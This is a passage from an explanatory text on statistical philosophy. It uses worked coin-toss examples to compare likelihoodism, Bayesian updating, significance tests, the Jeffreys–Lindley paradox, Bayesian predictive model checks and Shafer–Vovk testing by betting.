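Sober states the comparison as the law of likelihood: evidence E favours hypothesis H₁ over H₂ if and only if P(E | H₁) > P(E | H₂). It matters only which probability is larger, not how large either one is. For example, a long series of tosses with many tails favours a fair coin over one strongly biased towards heads, but the same series may count against the fair coin if the alternative is a coin biased towards tails. Sober's main target is the argument that complex organs are evidence for an intelligent designer because evolution would be very unlikely to produce them. Even if evolution made them improbable, we would still have to know how probable they are under design, and Sober complains that advocates of design have not addressed this.

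Some statisticians and philosophers, known as likelihoodists, would stop at such comparisons and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic*, restrict statistics to ratios of completely objective likelihoods. Bayesians also use prior probabilities, and sequence B illustrates why they need them. The hypothesis that somebody rigged the tosses to produce exactly B gives B a probability of 1, so the law of likelihood favours that hypothesis over a fair coin by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, to 1. Likelihoodists can accept this because the law describes only the evidence, not what anyone should believe.

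A Bayesian has to divide the prior probability of rigging among all the sequences that a cheat might have chosen. If every sequence gets an equal share, the division by 2¹⁰⁰ exactly cancels the gain, and observing B leaves the probability of rigging unchanged. Orderly sequences like A deserve more than an equal share, since a cheat or a faulty mechanism is more likely to produce them. The prior thus plays much the same role as a short description does in Gurevich and Passmore's version of Cournot's principle. In both cases, someone has to judge which patterns were worth considering before looking at the data.

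Royall held that observations have "no valid interpretation as evidence in relation to the single hypothesis". Deborah Mayo, a philosopher who defends significance testing, rejects this comparative view. In *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)* (2014), she objects that we can learn that one hypothesis is less likely than another, given the data, without knowing whether we have evidence for or against either, since both might be terrible. The five hypotheses about students and the word "data" support her objection, because the best of them was still a very poor account of 100 answers that all went the other way.

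The philosopher Ian Hacking, who introduced the law of likelihood in 1965, doubted by 1972 that a given likelihood ratio stands for the same strength of evidence in every problem. Vieland (2016), in *Measurement of Statistical Evidence*, agrees that the difficulty is real but argues that a suitable calibration could solve it. Bayesians can partly answer Hacking's doubt by pointing out that a ratio of 20 multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by 20 in any subject, but this holds only if the probabilities used to calculate the ratio are sound.

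### The likelihood principle and results that never occurred

Significance tests usually rely on a tail probability, or p-value. This is the probability, if the hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Bayesian updating uses only the probability of the observed result.

Suppose someone reports nine heads and three tails, with a tail on the last toss, and we want to know whether the coin favours heads. If the plan was to toss 12 times, the results at least as extreme are nine, ten, eleven and twelve heads. Their combined probability for a fair coin is 299/4,096, or 7.3 per cent. If the plan was to stop at the third tail, the results at least as extreme are those in which the third tail arrives on toss 12 or later, and their probability is 67/2,048, or 3.3 per cent. At the common threshold of 5 per cent, we would therefore reject the hypothesis that the coin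 is fair only if the plan was to stop at the third tail, even though the 12 tosses are the same.

According to the likelihood principle, everything we can learn about the hypotheses from the data is in the probabilities that those hypotheses give to the data actually observed, so the plan shouldn't matter. Under any plan, the probability of these tosses is θ⁹(1 − θ)³ times a factor that doesn't involve θ. The ratio of the probabilities under two values of θ is therefore the same for every plan, and updating leads to the same posterior. As *Likelihoodism and Guidance for Belief* explains, frequentist methods conflict with the principle because they let things other than these probabilities affect the weight of the evidence.

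Harold Jeffreys, the British geophysicist who developed the Bayesian approach to testing in the 1930s, famously objected to tail probabilities. Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, quotes Jeffreys as saying that a test can reject a true hypothesis "because it has not predicted observable results that have not occurred". In the coin example, ten, eleven and twelve heads did not occur, and it seems odd to count their improbability against the fair coin. Loredo (1990), in *From Laplace to Supernova SN 1987A*, also argues that tests should not depend on hypothetical data, and that a test needs an alternative hypothesis. Loredo credits the physicist Edwin Jaynes, among others, with giving Bayesian inference a firm logical foundation.

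The usual defence of tail probabilities is that they control how often a procedure misleads people. Someone who keeps tossing a fair coin until the tail probability drops below 5 per cent will eventually succeed, so a reader has good reason to ask when the experimenter planned to stop. A person can accept this defence, which concerns a method's reliability over many uses, and also accept the Bayesian complaint, which concerns what these 12 tosses show.

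### A rival model for sequences A and B

Updating on θ alone cannot distinguish A from B. In a rival model, the first toss is equally likely to be heads or tails, and each later toss differs from the one before it with an unknown chance s, which has a uniform prior between 0 and 1. This model describes a fair coin when s is one half and produces long runs when s is close to zero.

If a sequence of 100 tosses changes face c times, its probability for a given s is ½ × sᶜ(1 − s)⁹⁹⁻ᶜ. Averaging this over all values of s gives

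P(sequence | rival) = 1 / (200 × C(99, c))

Sequence A changes face once, and C(99, 1) is 99, so its probability under the rival model is 1/19,800. Sequence B changes face 50 times, and C(99, 50) is about 5 × 10²⁸. The Bayes factor compares the two models by dividing the probability of the data under one by their probability under the other.

| | Sequence A | Sequence B |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tosses, unknown θ | 9.8 × 10⁻³² | 9.8 × 10⁻³² |
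| Rival, unknown s | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.9 × 10⁻³² |
| Bayes factor in favour of the rival | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.01 |

Suppose the analyst thought the rival far-fetched and gave it a prior probability of one in a million. Sequence A would bring the odds to about 5 × 10²⁰ to 1 in the rival's favour, while sequence B would raise the rival's probability only to 1.01 in a million. Both sequences were equally improbable under the original model, but only A would change the analyst's mind. The best argument for the comparative view is that it explains this difference without needing a threshold, a test statistic or a pattern named in advance.

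The first 50 heads contribute nothing to this result. The original model allows for a coin that nearly always lands heads, so it gives 50 heads in a row a probability of 1/51, while the rival gives them only 1/100. The first tail is about equally improbable under both models. Under the original model, the next tails are further rare exceptions on a heads-heavy coin, whereas under the rival they are the start of a new run. After seven tails, the Bayes factor is about 2.4 million in favour of the rival, which is enough to overcome its one-in-a-million prior.

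Updating across both models also corrects the forecast for toss 101. After sequence A, the original model still gives even odds, but the rival, which now has nearly all the posterior probability, gives another tail a probability of 99/101, or 98 per cent.

A strict likelihoodist might object to averaging over s and θ because the uniform priors are not objective. Comparing the likelihoods at the best value of s and the best value of θ avoids the averaging and barely changes the conclusion. The ratio is about 2 × 10²⁷ for A and 1.005 for B.

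### The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox

For sequence A, a follower of Cournot's principle and a Bayesian with the rival model reach the same conclusion. But the two methods can disagree, and more data can widen the disagreement. Suppose a million tosses of a coin produce 501,288 heads. If the coin is fair, the number of heads has a standard deviation of 500, so this result is 2.576 standard deviations above the expected 500,000. The probability of a deviation at least this large in either direction is about 0.01, and many scientists would reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair.

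The probability of exactly 501,288 heads is about 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ if the coin is fair. It is just under 10⁻⁶ under the original Bayesian model, whose uniform prior for θ makes every count equally likely. The Bayes factor is therefore about 29 to 1 in favour of the fair coin.

The result was rather unlikely for a fair coin, but even less likely for a coin of unknown bias θ with a uniform prior. A fair coin concentrates nearly all its probability on a few thousand counts around half a million, while the uniform prior spreads its probability evenly over all 1,000,001 possible counts. *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* compares probability to a lump of clay to be divided among the possible outcomes, so that putting more on one means taking it from the others. Only values of θ between 0.5 and about 0.5026 make the data more probable than a fair coin does. These values hold about a quarter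 of one per cent of the uniform prior, and the rest of the prior lowers the average probability of the data.

If the tail probability stays near 0.01 while the number of tosses grows, the Bayes factor moves steadily towards the fair coin:

| Tosses | Heads | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63 | 3.7 to 1 against the fair coin |
| 10,000 | 5,129 | 2.9 to 1 for the fair coin |
| 1,000,000 | 501,288 | 29 to 1 for the fair coin |

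With a hundred times as many tosses, the range of θ that fits the data well is a tenth as wide and contains a tenth as much of the uniform prior. The Bayes factor in favour of the fair coin therefore grows with the square root of the number of tosses. Jeffreys described this effect in 1939, and Lindley made it famous in 1957. Lindley's version, which Robert recounts, uses measurements from a normal distribution to test whether its mean has some exact value. With 16,818 measurements and even prior odds, a result can be just significant at the 5 per cent level while the hypothesis being tested has a posterior probability of 95 per cent.

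In *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013), the physicist Robert Cousins mentions a trivial resolution of the paradox: the Bayesian and frequentist methods calculate different things, so their results need not agree. But he also notes that many people find it unnerving that two "hypothesis tests" can differ so much on the same data.

Robert adds that we shouldn't expect the tail probability to stay constant as data accumulate. If the coin is fair, the tail probability keeps fluctuating between 0 and 1. If it is biased, the deviation, measured in standard deviations, grows without limit, and both the tail probability and the Bayes factor for the fair coin go to zero. *Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (2025) relies on the same fact. If heads stayed at 50.1288 per cent over nine million further tosses, the Bayes factor would be about 10¹¹ to 1 against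 the fair coin. If those further tosses split evenly instead, it would be about 1,800 to 1 in favour of the fair coin. These results are reassuring about the long run, but they don't settle what to conclude from the million tosses we have.

### How much depends on the rival's prior

The most important reply is that the 29 to 1 depends on how widely the rival spreads its prior. Few people who suspect a coin of being biased think it might well land heads 90 per cent of the time. If we limit θ to a range around one half and keep the prior uniform within it, the same million tosses give very different results:

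| Prior for θ under the rival | Bayes factor after 501,288 heads |
|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 29 to 1 for the fair coin |
| Uniform from 0.4 to 0.6 | 5.8 to 1 for the fair coin |
| Uniform from 0.49 to 0.51 | 1.7 to 1 against the fair coin |
| Uniform from 0.495 to 0.505 | 3.5 to 1 against the fair coin |
| Exactly 0.501288 | 28 to 1 against the fair coin |

The last row shows the most that any rival of this kind can achieve, 28 to 1, and reaching it requires choosing θ to match the data. Someone who reads a tail probability of 0.01 as odds of 99 to 1 against the fair coin therefore exaggerates the evidence under every possible prior. But the table also shows a problem for Bayesians, since two analysts who agree about everything except the size of a plausible bias can draw opposite conclusions. Cousins finds this disturbing even in less extreme cases, where the Bayes factor favours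 the rival but its size depends heavily on a potentially arbitrary choice.

The problem is worse when the unknown quantity has no natural limits. Villa and Walker (2015), in *On the Mathematics of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, consider a rival whose prior variance keeps growing. The posterior probability of the exact hypothesis then tends to one. Robert sees nothing paradoxical in this, because a rival spread over an enormous range puts almost no probability near any particular observation, and someone who is completely undecided about the alternative should not choose it. Robert concludes that Bayes factors require a realistic alternative, a requirement that some people will consider a strength and others a weakness.

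Other proposals change the priors. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) describes a case in which the Bayes factor no longer depends on the sample size, though it claims to offer only a partial remedy. Robert's *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* (2022) mentions replacing the exact hypothesis with an interval, so that a single prior covers every possible value. This suits the coin, since no real coin has a chance of heads of exactly one half. With a uniform prior for θ and no special weight on one half, the posterior after 501,288 heads gives a probability of about 99.5 per cent that the coin favours heads, and makes it practically certain that the bias is smaller than 0.01. The remaining 0.5 per cent, the probability that the coin favours tails, is half the two-sided tail probability. The paradox therefore comes from giving a single exact value a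 substantial prior probability, which is sensible for some physical laws but less so for coins.

Cournot's principle is less exposed to the paradox than ordinary significance tests because its thresholds are much stricter. With a million tosses and Borel's human threshold of one in a million, a follower of the principle who had announced the test beforehand would reject the fair coin at about 502,446 heads. At that count the Bayes factor is also against the fair coin, by about 200 to 1 even with the uniform prior. A result at this threshold can favour the fair coin over the uniform prior only after roughly 39 billion tosses. Any fixed threshold eventually leads to this conflict, so avoiding it altogether requires lowering the threshold as the data accumulate.

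The result for sequence A is much less sensitive to the prior on s. Suppose the rival only allows s to lie between 0.4 and 0.6, which excludes any value that would make a single change of face likely. The Bayes factor in favour of the rival falls from 5 × 10²⁶ to about 11 million, which is still large enough to outweigh a prior probability of one in a million for the rival.

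## The case for checking a Bayesian model against its own predictions

Sequence A, 50 heads followed by 50 tails, produced an enormous Bayes factor against independent tosses, but only after someone had thought of a rival model in which each toss tends to match the one before. An analyst with no rival in mind can still simulate thousands of 100-toss sequences from the original model and see whether any look like A. Several well-known Bayesian statisticians recommend checks of this kind. They use updating to estimate a model's unknown quantities and treat criticism of the model as a separate step, which resembles a significance test.

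### Why estimation and criticism might need different methods

In 1980, George Box split a Bayesian model into a predictive factor and a posterior factor. He defended the use of both in *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics* (Box, 1982), where he argued that scientists alternate between estimation and criticism. In estimation, they take the model for granted and work out what the data imply about its unknown quantities. In criticism, they ask whether the data could plausibly have come from the model. Box thought Bayes' theorem completely solves the problem of estimation, but that criticism needs the tail probabilities that many Bayesians reject.

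Box's main argument concerns models that nobody has thought of. Suppose an investigator compares three models and gets posterior probabilities of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998, but has left out a fourth model that is a thousand times more probable, given the data, than the other three together. Including it would have reduced the third model's probability to about 0.001. Box thought that comparing the data with the third model's predictions would probably have exposed the problem and given clues to the fourth model. He objected that a method requiring a complete list of models at the start leaves no room for discovery.

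Box also had an answer to Jeffreys's complaint that tail probabilities count results that never occurred. He accepted the likelihood principle for estimation, where we temporarily assume that the model is true, but he thought it did not apply to criticizing the model. To judge whether a result is typical of a model, we need to know what else the model could have produced.

In his simplest example, the prior for the success rate has a mean of 0.2 and the weight of 20 earlier trials, and eight of ten new trials succeed. Under the prior predictive distribution, results no more probable than this one have a combined probability of 0.0013. Simply updating the prior gives a posterior mean of 0.4, which is close to neither the prior mean nor the observed rate of 0.8, and the calculation does not show that the prior and the data conflict.

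Box applied the same kind of check to a published regression analysis. The analysis shrank the estimated coefficients towards zero, which in Bayesian terms amounts to using a prior that favours small coefficients. Under that prior, estimates as far from zero as those in the data had a probability below 0.01, so Box considered the chosen amount of shrinkage discredited.

A bad prior can also lead to a bad decision. Theimer (2022), in *Bayesian Model Checking*, a guide for people who test equipment for US homeland security, considers a system that must work more than 90 per cent of the time. The testers will accept it if the posterior probability that it meets this requirement is above 0.9. An optimist starts with a Beta(99,1) prior, with a mean of 0.99. If the system then works in 68 of 80 trials, or 85 per cent, it still passes, because the prior outweighs the data. But the prior predictive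 probability of 12 or more failures is only about 1 in 26,000, so anyone who calculated it would question the prior before accepting the system.

### How to carry out a predictive check

Box's examples use the prior predictive distribution. The American statistician Donald Rubin helped shift attention to the posterior predictive distribution. In *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*, Rubin (1984) described a common belief that Bayesians should put all their effort into specifying one model, from which every inference follows automatically. He thought they also needed to calculate how often various results would occur if the model were true.

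Andrew Gelman, then Rubin's doctoral student, arrived at a similar idea while working on his thesis, as he recalls in *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks* (2014). The thesis was about reconstructing images, in which the brightness of a point can't be negative. He wanted to know whether his model's misfit, measured by a chi-squared statistic, was larger than it should be. The brightness constraints affected some fits and not others, which made it hard to find a distribution to compare the statistic with, so he obtained one by simulating data from the posterior.

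For a model with an unknown quantity θ, a posterior predictive check has five steps:

1. Choose a test statistic T that would reveal a failure that matters.
2. Draw a value of θ from the posterior distribution.
3. Use this θ to simulate a replicated data set, y_rep, of the same size as the real one.
4. Calculate T for the replicated data.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 thousands of times and see where the observed value, T(y), falls among the simulated values.

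Drawing θ from the prior in step 2 turns this into a prior predictive check. The user guide for Stan, a program for fitting Bayesian models, treats the two checks as cases of one idea that differ only in whether the analyst conditions on the observed data.

The distributions of replicated data are

p(y_rep) = ∫ p(y_rep | θ) p(θ) dθ (prior predictive)

p(y_rep | y) = ∫ p(y_rep | θ) p(θ | y) dθ (posterior predictive)

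Each integral averages the predictions over all values of θ, weighted by the prior in the first case and by the posterior in the second. If large values of T indicate a poor fit, the corresponding tail probabilities are

prior predictive tail probability = Pr(T(y_rep) ≥ T(y))

posterior predictive tail probability = Pr(T(y_rep) ≥ T(y) | y)

In both formulas, T(y) is the value already observed and only y_rep varies. If small values are the suspicious ones, ≥ becomes ≤.

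Gelman (2011), in *Induction and Deduction in Bayesian Data Analysis*, gives an example that closely resembles sequence A. Twenty trials produce two ones, then five zeros, five ones and eight zeros. The model treats the trials as independent with a common θ and a uniform prior, so the posterior is Beta(8,14). The record switches between ones and zeros three times, while replicated records switch about eight times on average. The two-sided tail probability is 0.03. Gelman chose this statistic because he considered the independence assumption, not the prior, the questionable part of the model.

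### Three tail probabilities for sequence A

Let T be the number of runs, which is two for sequence A and 51 for sequence B. After either sequence, the posterior for θ is Beta(51,51), and replicated sequences have about 50 runs on average, with a standard deviation of about five, so B is typical. If we simulated 10,000 sequences, the lowest number of runs would usually be around 30, so we would learn only that two runs are far outside the model's normal range.

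We can calculate the exact probability of at most two runs, but it depends on which replicated sequences we compare A with:

| How the replicated tosses arise | Heads in 100 replicated tosses | Probability of at most two runs |
|---|---|---|
| θ drawn from the uniform prior | Every count from 0 to 100 equally probable | 0.02 |
| θ drawn from the posterior, Beta(51,51) | Usually between 36 and 64 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
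| Number of heads held at 50 | Exactly 50 | 2 × 10⁻²⁹ |

As before, nearly all of the 2 per cent comes from two outcomes, 100 heads and 100 tails. Neither looks anything like A, but very lopsided coins often produce one or the other.

Updating on 50 heads and 50 tails practically rules out such coins. An analyst who started with a Beta(51,51) prior, perhaps after seeing 100 tosses of the same coin on another day, would have obtained the second figure from a prior predictive check. The difference between the first two rows therefore comes entirely from the analyst's beliefs about θ, not from beliefs about how the tosses are connected.

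Even the second figure comes mostly from biased coins. If θ were exactly one half, the probability of at most two runs would be 1.6 × 10⁻²⁸, about three billion times smaller. The posterior gives only a tiny probability to values of θ near 0.25 and 0.75, roughly five standard deviations from the centre, but long runs are so much more likely there that these values contribute more to the average than values around one half do.

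The third figure does not depend on θ. Given 50 heads, all C(100,50) arrangements are equally probable, and only A and its mirror image have two runs, so the probability of two runs is 2/C(100,50).

This last method predates posterior predictive checks. In *The house is stronger than the foundations*, an online exchange with Gelman, Oliver Maclaren attributes the method to the statistician David Cox, who associated it with Fisher. The analyst finds a sufficient statistic, a summary that contains all the information the data hold about θ. For coin tosses, this is the number of heads. The analyst uses the summary to estimate θ and the remaining information, in this case the order of the tosses, to check the model.

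Maclaren considers posterior predictive checks essentially the same as Cox's method, since the data affect the posterior only through the sufficient statistic. The two small probabilities for A show that the methods are related but not identical. A posterior predictive check uses the observed number of heads to update θ but lets that number vary in the replications, whereas Cox's method holds it fixed.

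Gelman has reservations about holding such totals fixed. In the same exchange, he criticises a similar practice for tables of counts, because almost nobody fixes the totals before running an experiment. Likewise, nobody arranged for the coin to land heads 50 times. But fixing the total gives a probability that doesn't depend on any prior. For sequence A, the choice between 10⁻¹⁹ and 10⁻²⁹ makes no practical difference, but the choice between either of them and 0.02 does.

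### Why the number of heads raises no alarm

If we use the number of heads as the test statistic, sequence A passes every version of the check. The prior predictive distribution gives all 101 possible counts the same probability. Box's criterion adds up the probabilities of all results no more probable than the observed one, so it equals 1 for every count. Theimer finds the same in the equipment example and considers it appropriate, since someone who claims no prior knowledge should not be surprised by any number of successes.

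A posterior predictive check does no better, because updating adjusts θ to match whatever number of heads is observed. Replicated sequences have 50 heads on average, and the probability of at least 50 is about 0.53. Even after 100 heads in a row, which lead to a Beta(101,1) posterior, the probability of another 100 heads is 101/201, or just over one half.

Gelman doesn't consider this a defect, because he thinks a check that can hardly ever fail only concerns an aspect of the data that the model fits automatically. But passing such a check is therefore no evidence for the rest of the model. Gelman and Shalizi make a similar point using Deborah Mayo's idea that a good result supports a model only if the test would probably have gone badly had the model been wrong.

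Applying Box's criterion to the complete sequence doesn't remove the need to choose a statistic, because the probability of the raw data is no better as a test statistic than it was as a direct measure of suspicion. Sequences with exactly 50 heads are the least probable ones under the uniform prior, and together they have a probability of 1/101, so the criterion gives just under 1 per cent for both A and B. At a threshold of 1 per cent, we would reject the model after an ordinary sequence, and we still couldn't tell the two apart.

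We can make the number of heads informative by fitting the model to only part of the data. After the first 50 tosses of A, all heads, the posterior is Beta(51,1), which gives 50 tails in the next 50 tosses a probability of about 5 × 10⁻³⁰. Checking the number of heads therefore exposes a severe failure when we fit the model to the first half and test it on the second, although the same check found nothing when we used the full sequence for both.

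### Changing a model after a failed check

According to Gelman, many Bayesians were once hostile to all such checks. At a 1991 conference on Bayesian statistics, he heard poster presenters call them illegitimate because they thought a Bayesian model expressed a subjective opinion and therefore couldn't be tested. Gelman and Shalizi respond that the prior is just another assumption of the model. Statisticians usually choose it partly for convenience and rarely believe it literally. Since it affects the model's predictions, they can check it along with the model's other assumptions.

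One of their own projects shows how a check can lead to a better model. Gelman and colleagues wanted to know how income affects voting in each of the 50 US states. They sorted survey respondents into five income groups, coded x = −2 for the poorest to x = 2 for the richest, and began with the model

Pr(votes Republican) = logit⁻¹(aₛ + bx)

Here logit⁻¹ converts any number into a probability. The value aₛ allows each state s to lean towards one party, while the single value b makes the effect of income the same in every state. The researchers then plotted the average survey response for each income group in each state and compared these averages with the fitted curves. The curves did not fit, so the researchers replaced b with 50 separate income slopes, one bₛ for each state.

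With the new model, the researchers came to understand the election differently. They found that the difference between rich and poor voters was much larger in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election, this model also failed, particularly at estimating the votes of separate ethnic groups, so they expanded it again to let support rise and fall irregularly with income.

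They based these changes on graphs and reported no tail probability. A graph can reveal the direction of a misfit as well as its existence, and this one suggested what to add to the model. A graph also suggested a change to the model in an earlier study of redistricting, the redrawing of electoral boundaries. The usual model assumed that redistricting shifts partisan bias by a constant amount. When Gelman and the political scientist Gary King plotted the data, they saw that bias before an election predicted bias afterwards much more strongly where there had been no redistricting. Once they allowed for this, they found that the main effect of redistricting was to reduce partisan bias, not to give either party an advantage.

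Another of Gelman's checks concerned a regression model for elections to the US Congress. The model implied that its predictions should be wrong by more than 20 percentage points in about 0.4 per cent of districts. The actual rate was 0.8 per cent where the incumbent was running again and 2.6 per cent where the seat was open. Simulations showed that neither rate could plausibly have occurred under the model, which assumed normally distributed errors. The statistic identifies the fault quite precisely, since it shows that large errors are more common than the model implies, especially in open seats.

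Someone who relies on updating alone could reply that each of these improved models was available all along, and that the analyst should write down the alternative the graph suggests and let updating compare it with the original. Gelman and Shalizi agree with building a larger model, preferably one that contains the old model as a special case. But they see no way to include every model that might be needed. They point out that by about 1900, physicists knew from Mercury's orbit and other anomalies that Newtonian physics had serious problems, although they did not yet have relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it.

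### How much of this is Cournot's principle?

When something happens that a model made very improbable, both Cournot's followers and these Bayesians take it as a sign that the model is wrong. Gelman and Shalizi accept that this is not a strict refutation, which would require the model to rule out the result completely. They differ most from Cournot's followers in how much they fix in advance and in what they do after a failure.

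A prior predictive check can satisfy the principle exactly. Before the tosses, the analyst can name a statistic and predict that its tail probability will not fall below one in a million. If the model is true, this prediction has at most a one-in-a-million chance of failing. But choosing the statistic in advance is not enough to make the test useful. With the uniform prior, the tail probability for a low number of runs can never fall below 2/101, the probability of a single run, so a prediction based on this statistic could not fail.

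A posterior predictive check departs further from the principle because it compares the observed sequence with a distribution that depends on that same sequence through the posterior. The figure of 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ is therefore not a probability that the original model gave to an event named before the tosses. Critics object that the check uses the data twice, which also affects how often such checks flag a model. The analyst can avoid the problem for sequence A by looking only at the first 50 tosses, announcing a prediction for the next 50, and then checking it.

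Often the analyst hasn't chosen the statistic in advance either, but picks it after plotting the data and noticing something odd. Box admired people's ability to see patterns, but warned that they can find one in almost any data, and he wanted significance tests to keep this ability in check. A tail probability can't provide that check if the analyst picks the statistic because of the pattern. The 0.03 for Gelman's record of 20 trials would then be weak evidence, whereas the probabilities for A are small enough to allow for any realistic number of alternative patterns.

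Gelman is less concerned about this because he doesn't use checks to decide whether a model is true. He and Shalizi believe that every model used in social science is false and could be rejected at any threshold with enough data. A rejection would then mainly show that the sample was large. It is more useful to know which features of the data the model fails to reproduce and whether those failures affect the conclusions the researcher cares about. A small misfit in an unimportant feature may be harmless even if its tail probability is one in a billion.

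This view suits regression models of voters better than models of coin tosses. Independence may describe a properly tossed coin extremely accurately, so it would be surprising to find that it fails. Gelman's approach also doesn't specify what result would make an analyst abandon a model, whereas Cournot's followers wanted a threshold for deciding this. He admits that deciding what to do after a check takes judgment and goes beyond Bayesian inference, which some Bayesians regard as incoherent.

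### Current advice on predictive checks

Recent guidance emphasizes graphs and repeated checking more than a single tail probability. Säilynoja, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow*, advise analysts to plot the data alongside the predictions. If the two differ, the analyst should consider improving the model or should trust its predictions less. They stress that no general graph or number can reveal every fault, so most analyses need some checks designed for the specific problem.

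The wrong graph can hide a fault in a model. Smooth curves, for example, can conceal sudden jumps or hard limits in the data, so Säilynoja and colleagues recommend testing whether a graph represents the data properly before using it to judge a model. They often prefer plots of 100 dots, each standing for one per cent of the distribution. A bar chart of coin tosses shows only the number of heads and tails, so sequence A would look perfect. A plot of the tosses in order would reveal the problem.

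They also recommend different checks at different stages. Before fitting a model, analysts can compare its prior predictions with what they know about the subject. The uniform prior for the coin gives a probability of about 59 per cent to fewer than 30 or more than 70 heads in 100 tosses. Few people would expect such results so often from an ordinary coin, so this check would suggest a narrower prior. After fitting, analysts can compare the data with posterior predictions, or they can fit the model to part of the data and compare its predictions with the rest, which avoids using the same data twice.

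In their book *Bayesian Workflow*, Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues (2026) treat such checks as part of a longer process. Gelman explains in *The Bayesian Workflow book is coming* that the book covers topics missing from his earlier textbook, including how to work through a series of models fitted to the same data. Much of this advice also applies to non-Bayesians, and *Statistical Workflow* (Gelman, Vehtari and McElreath, 2025) emphasises how much Bayesian and non-Bayesian statistics have in common in practice.

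In *Reviews of our Bayesian Workflow book* (2026), Gelman also recommends simulating data from one model and fitting another to them. This takes effort because the analyst must specify the whole process that generates the data. For the coin, we could simulate tosses that tend to repeat and then fit the model of independent tosses. If the coin repeats its last face 70 per cent of the time, 100 tosses contain about 30 changes of face on average, compared with about 48 in replications from the fitted model, and a check on the number of runs will nearly always detect the problem. If it repeats only 55 per cent of the time, the average rises to about 45 changes, and a check at the 5 per cent level will usually miss the problem.

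## The case for testing a model by betting against it

A predictive check lets the analyst choose a statistic after seeing the data, but a bet must be placed beforehand. Shafer and Vovk have built a method of statistical testing on this difference. They treat a model's probabilities as betting odds and let a bettor play against them, starting with a fixed stake and never risking more. Multiplying the stake by a large factor counts as evidence against the model, and the factor, known as the betting score or e-value, measures the strength of that evidence. In *Testing by betting*, Shafer (2020) explains that the bettor can use play money or a trivial sum, since the bet is only meant "to make a point".

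### The betting game

In each round of the game, a forecaster announces probabilities for the next outcome and a skeptic bets at the corresponding odds. The third player, Reality, stands for whatever determines the outcome. For example, if the forecaster gives a coin a 1/4 probability of landing tails, a one-unit bet on tails returns four units if it does and nothing otherwise.

The skeptic's money after each round forms the capital process. In the version that Vovk (2023), in *Logic of subjective probability*, sets out, the capital starts at K₀ = 1 and changes by the rule

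Kₙ = Kₙ₋₁ × fₙ(yₙ)

Here yₙ is the outcome of round n, and fₙ is the skeptic's bet, which assigns each possible outcome a factor that multiplies the skeptic's capital if that outcome occurs. The skeptic must choose fₙ before seeing yₙ. No factor may be negative, so the skeptic can never lose more than the original stake. The average factor, weighted by the forecaster's probabilities, must equal 1, so the bet is fair if those probabilities are right.

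The forecaster can be a person, a theory or a computer program. It can also be a Bayesian model, because such a model gives a probability for every toss. After h heads in n tosses, a model with a uniform prior gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) on the next toss. The skeptic therefore bets against the updated model at every stage, so the test takes full account of what the model learns from the tosses.

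In *Improving Data Analysis by Testing by Betting*, Shafer (2024) adds that a skeptic who makes several separate bets against the same forecaster must report the total winnings divided by the total stakes, not just the successful bets. The skeptic also may not borrow to continue betting, or claim a high score from the middle of the game after going on to lose the money.

### Why a large score is unlikely if the model is right

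If the forecaster's probabilities are correct, a large score is improbable however long the game lasts. Jean Ville, the French mathematician who introduced this use of betting strategies in 1939, proved that a skeptic's chance of ever multiplying the stake by 1/α is then at most α. For example, the chance of ever multiplying it by 100 is at most 1 per cent.

To prove this, suppose the skeptic stops betting as soon as the capital reaches 1/α. Every bet was fair, and not betting is also fair, so the expected capital after any n rounds is still 1. Let p be the probability that the capital has reached 1/α by round n. In those cases the skeptic holds at least 1/α, and in all other cases at least zero, so the expected capital is at least p/α. Since the expected capital is 1, p can't be larger than α. This is true for every n, so the chance of ever reaching 1/α is also at most α.

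Cournot's principle corresponds to the simplest bet in this game. If a model gives an event a probability of α and the skeptic puts the whole stake on it, the bet returns 1/α times the stake if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A bet on a prespecified event with a probability of one in a million therefore returns a million times the stake, and rejecting the model when the event happens means rejecting it because the bet succeeded. The game needs no separate rule that the event must be named beforehand, because a bet has to be placed before the result is known.

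Betting also answers the lottery objection. If someone bets one unit on each of ten million tickets, the winning bet will return ten million units. The total stake was also ten million units, so the score is 1 and the draw has not lost any credibility.

An all-or-nothing bet pays nothing for a near miss. The event "at most two runs, with at least ten heads and at least ten tails" has a probability of about 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ under the Bayesian model, so a bet on it would return about 4 × 10¹⁴ times the stake after sequence A. If the coin had produced 25 heads, 50 tails and 25 heads, which is almost as suspicious, the skeptic would have lost the whole stake. A more flexible bet pays different amounts for different sequences.

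### Betting on sequence A

Suppose the Bayesian model of independent tosses sets the odds, and the skeptic suspects that the coin tends to repeat its last result. The skeptic bets according to the rival model, in which each toss differs from the last with an unknown chance s. Before each toss, the skeptic divides all their capital between heads and tails in proportion to the rival model's probabilities.

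After 50 heads and one tail, the skeptic has 0.52 of the original stake. The Bayesian model gives another tail a probability of 2/53, so a unit bet on tails would return 26.5. The rival gives tails a probability of 50/52, so the skeptic puts about 96 per cent of the capital on tails and the rest on heads. When the coin lands tails, the capital grows by a factor of about 25.

| Point in sequence A | Skeptic's capital |
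|---|---|
| Start | 1 |
| After 50 heads | 0.51 |
| After the first tail | 0.52 |
| After the second tail | 13 |
| After the third tail | 230 |
| After the fourth tail | 3,040 |
| After the fiftieth tail | 5 × 10²⁶ |

If the Bayesian model's probabilities were right, the chance of ever reaching such a sum would be at most about 2 × 10⁻²⁷, by Ville's inequality. After sequence B, the same strategy would leave the skeptic with 1.01 times the stake.

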